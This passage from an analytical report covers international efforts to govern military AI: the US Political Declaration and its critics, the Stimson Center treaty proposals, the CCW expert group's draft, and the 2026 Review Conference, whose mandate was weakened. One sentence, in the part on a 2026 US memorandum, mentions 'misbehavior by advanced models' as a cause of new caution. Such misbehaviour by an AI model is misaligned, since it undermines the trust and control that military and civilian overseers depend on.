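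Several delegates attributed the fall in support to tension between the United States and Europe, which they told Reuters had made governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Between Seoul and A Coruña, the tension grew and the policies became more concrete, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which mattered more. If tension was the main cause, the same text might have drawn wide support in 2024, whereas Afina's explanation implies that governments supported the earlier documents partly because they were less concrete.

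Horowitz and Kahn urge middle powers to continue with or without the United States and China, and to take over the practical training and assistance once provided through the Declaration. Kenya has since announced that it will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security.

### The dispute over voluntary commitments

On the day the United States presented the Declaration, the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, called it constructive but inadequate. In the association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), senior fellow Michael Klare argued that the Declaration's principles are not enforceable rules and warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". The association wanted governments to negotiate on autonomous weapons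 and secure continued human control over decisions to use lethal force.

Other critics thought the Declaration would do harm. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted in the American Journal of International Law, called it an attempt to undermine work toward a treaty. That is hard to establish, because the United States had opposed a binding agreement well before the Declaration, and the text expressly leaves talks in other forums unaffected. Still, the Declaration could have given hesitant governments a more comfortable alternative to a treaty.

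Kahn defends the Declaration as a confidence-building measure and sees its coverage of every military use of AI as its great advantage. Each state that tests its systems properly makes an adversary less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack, whether or not a court could compel the testing. Kahn also thinks the United States missed an opportunity when it adopted its own standards but did little to persuade others to copy them. Only 16 countries took part in the Pentagon's earlier forum for sharing practice on military AI.

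Kahn does not expect the Declaration to work alone, and compares it to Cold War measures. The Washington–Moscow hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and advance notice of major troop movements each addressed a different way rivals might misread one another, and together they reinforced a norm. This comparison favors the Declaration less than Kahn suggests. The Cold War measures applied between adversaries, who could see whether the other side answered the hotline or gave notice of an exercise. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a defense ministry has trained its operators to question a machine's output, and the most important adversaries of the United States never endorsed the Declaration.

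Klare and Kahn disagree largely because they have different problems in mind. Klare is thinking of a government that wants to use a dangerous weapon and needs to be stopped, while Kahn is mostly thinking of one that would prefer reliable systems but lacks the knowledge or procedures to get them. A voluntary agreement can plausibly help the second government but offers little protection against the first.

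Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so an unenforced promise offers little assurance.

Testing does not fit this description well. An army has a reason to keep its promise to test targeting software even if its enemy tests nothing, because faulty software may direct fire at its own soldiers. But a government that expects war within weeks may decide that it cannot spare the time.

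Restraint in combat is a harder case. Suppose a program finds targets twice as fast as human analysts but more often mistakes civilians for fighters. A commander who refuses to use it near a town gives up speed mostly to protect people on the other side of the front. If the enemy doesn't show the same restraint, the commander will be under pressure to start using the program there. Klare's objection seems right here, although a treaty would face some of the same pressure.

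### Whether any state has changed its conduct

There appears to be no published evidence that any state has changed how it builds or uses military AI because of the Declaration or the summits. Three years after the first summit, Horowitz and Kahn, who favor this kind of cooperation, wrote that states were deploying military AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they had any policies at all.

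The American record shows why influence would be difficult to prove. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before it presented the Declaration. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias directly to the 2020 principles. The United States was therefore asking other states to adopt practices it had already chosen, so its compliance is not evidence of whether the Declaration works.

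Good practice can also continue for reasons unrelated to the Declaration. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders US security agencies to adopt AI faster but also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, much as the Declaration does. By then the administration had lost interest in the Declaration. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare attributes the new caution to other causes, including misbehavior by advanced models and a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use.

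Counting national policies also would not show whether endorsement changed them. Even if 40 of 50 endorsing states required tests before deployment, compared with 30 of 140 other states, 36 of the 40 might have had the requirement before they endorsed anything. At most four would then have changed their rules afterward, and the agreement would mainly have attracted states that already agreed with it. Better evidence would be a case in which an army created a review after its government endorsed the Declaration, cited the Declaration as the reason, and then delayed or rejected a system that it would otherwise have used.

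Endorsing states could supply some of this evidence, since they promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The Declaration sets no common format or deadline for these reports, and each government can decide that a general statement of its principles is enough.

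## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

In September 2023, Richard Ponzio, who directed the Stimson Center's Global Governance, Justice & Security program, and three Stimson colleagues called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Their proposal appeared in the *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, which the Center published with the Doha Forum and a Qatari research institute two months before the United States announced the first endorsements of its Political Declaration. They were responding to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had asked states that July to conclude such a treaty by 2026. States will miss that date. In November 2026, the members of the CCW agreed only to spend up to two more years on an "instrument" that may or may not be legally binding.

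### Stimson's treaty proposals

Ponzio and colleagues did not expect the United States, Russia or China to accept a full treaty at first, so they proposed that, at a minimum, no state should have nuclear weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. They thought every government had an interest in keeping people in control of nuclear escalation, and that a successful ban would build trust for limits on conventional weapons.

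This minimum would not address a large risk. If warning software mistakes sunlight for missiles and a commander orders a nuclear strike in response, a human has still made the decision, so the ban would not apply. The CCW is also the wrong place to adopt the ban, since that convention covers conventional weapons.

Their more original idea is the "digital advocate", software that every autonomous weapon would have to include. Ponzio and colleagues argue that a machine that takes over soldiers' decisions needs an equivalent of their training in the laws of war. While operators are in contact with the weapon, the advocate would warn them if an instruction seemed likely to break international humanitarian law. If they lost contact, it would force the weapon to follow the law's principles for the rest of the mission. Governments that refuse to reveal a weapon's source code might be willing to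 release the advocate's, which would give rivals some reassurance.

This seems unlikely to work in the cases that matter most. A drone that loses contact over a town while searching for a rocket launcher might misidentify a crane truck as one in its camera images. If the advocate relies on the same camera, it will approve the strike. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the law weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. The drone may not have received word that the battle in which the launcher mattered ended an hour earlier.

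If a state released the code, other states could not tell whether the published version was the one inside the weapon, and an enemy could study it to learn which disguises make the weapon hold its fire. A rule that a weapon must abandon its attack when it loses contact would be easier to write and test. But armies would resist it, because they want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when enemies jam their radio links.

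The Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, by Ponzio and a partly different team, proposes a treaty to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The treaty proposal does not mention digital advocates. The report also recommends an international advisory board of lawyers, military ethicists, engineers and religious leaders. Another proposal would limit autonomous weapons to the targets that similar remotely piloted weapons may attack. That would restrict very little, since a remotely piloted drone may already attack any lawful target, including people. The main worry about an autonomous drone is whether it can recognize a lawful target without help.

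The most important change was the choice of forum. In 2023 Ponzio and colleagues wanted governments to build on the CCW talks. In 2024 they called the UN General Assembly a suitable place to negotiate the treaty, beginning with a resolution in its First Committee, where no single state has a veto. They had also seen states weaken the language on military AI in the Pact for the Future, the main document of a UN summit that September. The first draft committed governments to developing "norms, rules and principles" for military AI, while the third revision referred to identifying and addressing its risks.

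### What the expert group drafted

The CCW's members created the GGE on autonomous weapons in 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group's last mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. That wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as governments that opposed one. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group and revised its "rolling text" as the talks went on.

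The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", a system still counts if it can be used only to damage objects or injure people. It also counts if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand.

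Delegates later asked whether the characterization covers a weapon when people choose a group of targets. According to a UN transcript of the 2026 talks, the answer was that it depends on who picks out the individual objects. If officers find a particular column of six tanks and send a weapon to destroy it, they have determined the group themselves. If they send the weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects targets within a class, and the characterization covers it.

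At the September 2025 session, delegations were still arguing over other wording, including the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The choice of nouns matters because an officer can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and then have no further contact with it, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene.

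Forty-two states made a joint statement at that session. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, according to a UN transcript (2026) of a later meeting. It had agreed on elements of an instrument but left it to the Review Conference in November to decide whether to negotiate one.

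### The definition problem

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defense policy at the Pentagon, argue that governments still do not know what they are negotiating about. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, they note that the experts had only recently agreed, after a decade, on how to characterize these weapons and had not yet defined them. One person may use "autonomous weapon" to mean a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, and another to mean a machine that decides by itself whom to kill and when. Horowitz and Kahn think this confusion contributed to the Pentagon's public break with Anthropic, because the company's chief executive and the Pentagon defined their terms differently.

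Horowitz and Kahn see autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and how people choose to use it. Militaries have used some autonomy in weapons for decades. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun that can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. A ban on every weapon that can engage a target by itself would cover both, and few navies would give up a gun that protects their crews from missiles.

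They also separate weapons from the decisions made before weapons are used. Commanders first decide to start an operation, then choose targets, and then use particular weapons. Decision-support systems, such as the software US forces used in the war on Iran, belong to the second stage and are not weapons, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons does not rule out a treaty. Laws often regulate things that vary by degree, such as the speed of a car. Negotiators could also accept a broad characterization and attach different rules to different uses. The 2024 Stimson report reproduces a diagram by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that lists some of the relevant factors, including the type of target, how long the system operates, how well its user understands it and how predictable its surroundings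 are.

A made-up example shows how much these factors matter. Suppose a drone searches for rocket launchers on its own and mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it scans for a launcher. Over a town where 300 civilian vehicles pass each hour, it would scan 1,800 in a six-hour patrol and make about two mistakes. If it could search for only 20 minutes, above a desert road with 30 civilian vehicles an hour, it would scan ten, and the chance of a mistake would be about 1 percent. The drone is equally autonomous in both cases. A rule limiting where and how long it searches would protect civilians here without anyone having to decide whether the drone is "fully" autonomous.

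### Whether new law is needed

Governments that oppose a treaty and those that want one agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough. Ponzio and colleagues noted in 2023 that CCW members as different as Pakistan, Japan, the United Kingdom and Austria had all signed papers affirming the law's principles.

#### Relying on existing law

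The United States largely favors leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting. The United Kingdom has also preferred to rely on existing law.

The best argument for this view is that the law already governs the effects of an attack, whatever technology is used. A treaty written for the systems of 2027 could soon be out of date. It might also forbid a weapon that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than a frightened young soldier does. The governments most likely to misuse such weapons would probably refuse to join.

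This position is weak because each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Two armies could examine the same drone and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about whether it may search a town unsupervised. Existing law does not specify how long such a search may last or whether an operator must be able to stop it.

#### A binding treaty

A treaty could settle such questions in advance, and in the same way for every member. It would also be more durable than a voluntary commitment. The United States suspended its work on the Political Declaration after a change of administration, whereas leaving a treaty normally requires formal notice and a public explanation to allies.

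Militaries have used drones that strike targets independently in a few conflicts but have not yet deployed them widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. States find it easier to renounce a weapon before their armies depend on it, which is one reason the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law, wants governments to act soon. The title of a post on its law and policy blog sums up its position: *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

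Verification remains the main difficulty, since an army could change a drone's software the day after an inspection. As with the rules for uncrewed vessels, a treaty would work best if it regulated visible conduct, such as the use of autonomous weapons in towns.

#### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most serious treaty proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons. Guterres called for banning those that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and for regulating all the others. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It would limit the rest by target, duration, area and scale of use.

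This approach addresses much of Horowitz and Kahn's objections. A ship could keep its automatic gun, because the gun fires at missiles over open water under a crew's supervision. A drone that searches a city for anyone holding a rifle would fall under the ICRC's ban, because it could not reliably tell a soldier from a shopkeeper guarding a store or a fighter trying to surrender.

Guterres's formula is weaker than the ICRC's on one point, because existing law already forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply with it. A ban defined in those terms adds little unless the treaty also names the weapons. The ICRC's proposal does name a category, but governments would have to give up more to accept it, because some armies will want to use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers, whom they may lawfully attack by other means.

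This position has the strongest case of the three. Its supporters concede that existing law supplies the basic principles, and they want a treaty to answer the practical questions that those principles leave each army to decide. They still have to persuade the countries that are building the weapons.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, and had to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. In October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

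A dispute over observers' rights delayed the conference's opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 members, so this was probably a clear majority, although the campaign's earlier count had included a few states outside the convention.

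The most detailed account of the drafting is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. According to Løvold, supporters gave up one part of the proposed mandate after another.

| When | Proposed task | Proposed result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
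| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument with no settled content or legal status |

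Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized any negotiations. Much of this happened behind closed doors, and Løvold is not a neutral observer. But *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also named Russia among the countries slowing the talks on Friday.

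There is less evidence about the United States. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States and writes that both had gradually weakened the text, but attributes the final objections only to Russia. The United States had opposed a timetable for a binding treaty before the conference, and may not have needed to block the result itself once Russia refused.

Because the talks required consensus, Russia could reject each draft and wait for a weaker one. Under majority voting, a state that wants softer language must offer something for it, or the others will go ahead without it. Treaty supporters kept making concessions because the alternative was no mandate, and in return they got only Russia's agreement to continue. Moodie and Zhang had warned in 2022 about the power consensus gives to a single opponent.

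The effect of the last change of verb is less clear. The 2:00 a.m. text already read "negotiate, by consensus", so Russia could also have blocked any treaty those negotiations produced. The earlier removal of the word "protocol" probably matters more, because delegates can now spend two years disputing whether the document should be binding before they settle what it should require. States may still turn it into a binding protocol if none of them objects.

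Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

### The General Assembly as an alternative

The General Assembly is the obvious alternative, as Ponzio and colleagues suggested in 2024. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that stressed their dangers and asked for a report on governments' views. In December 2024 it widened the discussion to military AI in general with resolution 79/239, which the United States voted for.

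American policy then changed. On November 6, 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two more resolutions on military AI, but the First Committee approved them. Governments discussed the subject in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026.

Winning such votes is easier than negotiating a treaty. Many governments will support a resolution that asks for a report or a meeting, but some would hesitate to start treaty talks that the main military powers intend to boycott. The First Committee usually finishes its work in early November, so its next regular chance to act on the Review Conference's result will be in autumn 2027. By then the CCW's new talks will be well under way, and opponents of a second process can argue that it would undermine them.

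Ponzio and colleagues expect a treaty on autonomous weapons to put pressure on the largest militaries even if they don't join. They cite the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, and credit it with the destruction of large stockpiles and some influence on how states fight. But Russia and Ukraine, neither of which joined the convention, have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States, which hasn't joined either, supplied them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania withdrew from the convention in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

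Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatize than cluster munitions. Unexploded cluster bomblets kill farmers and children for years after a war, and anyone can photograph them. After a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A General Assembly treaty could address this by requiring armies to record who authorized each attack and what the weapon did afterward, but outsiders would see those records only if the treaty's members also agreed to share them.
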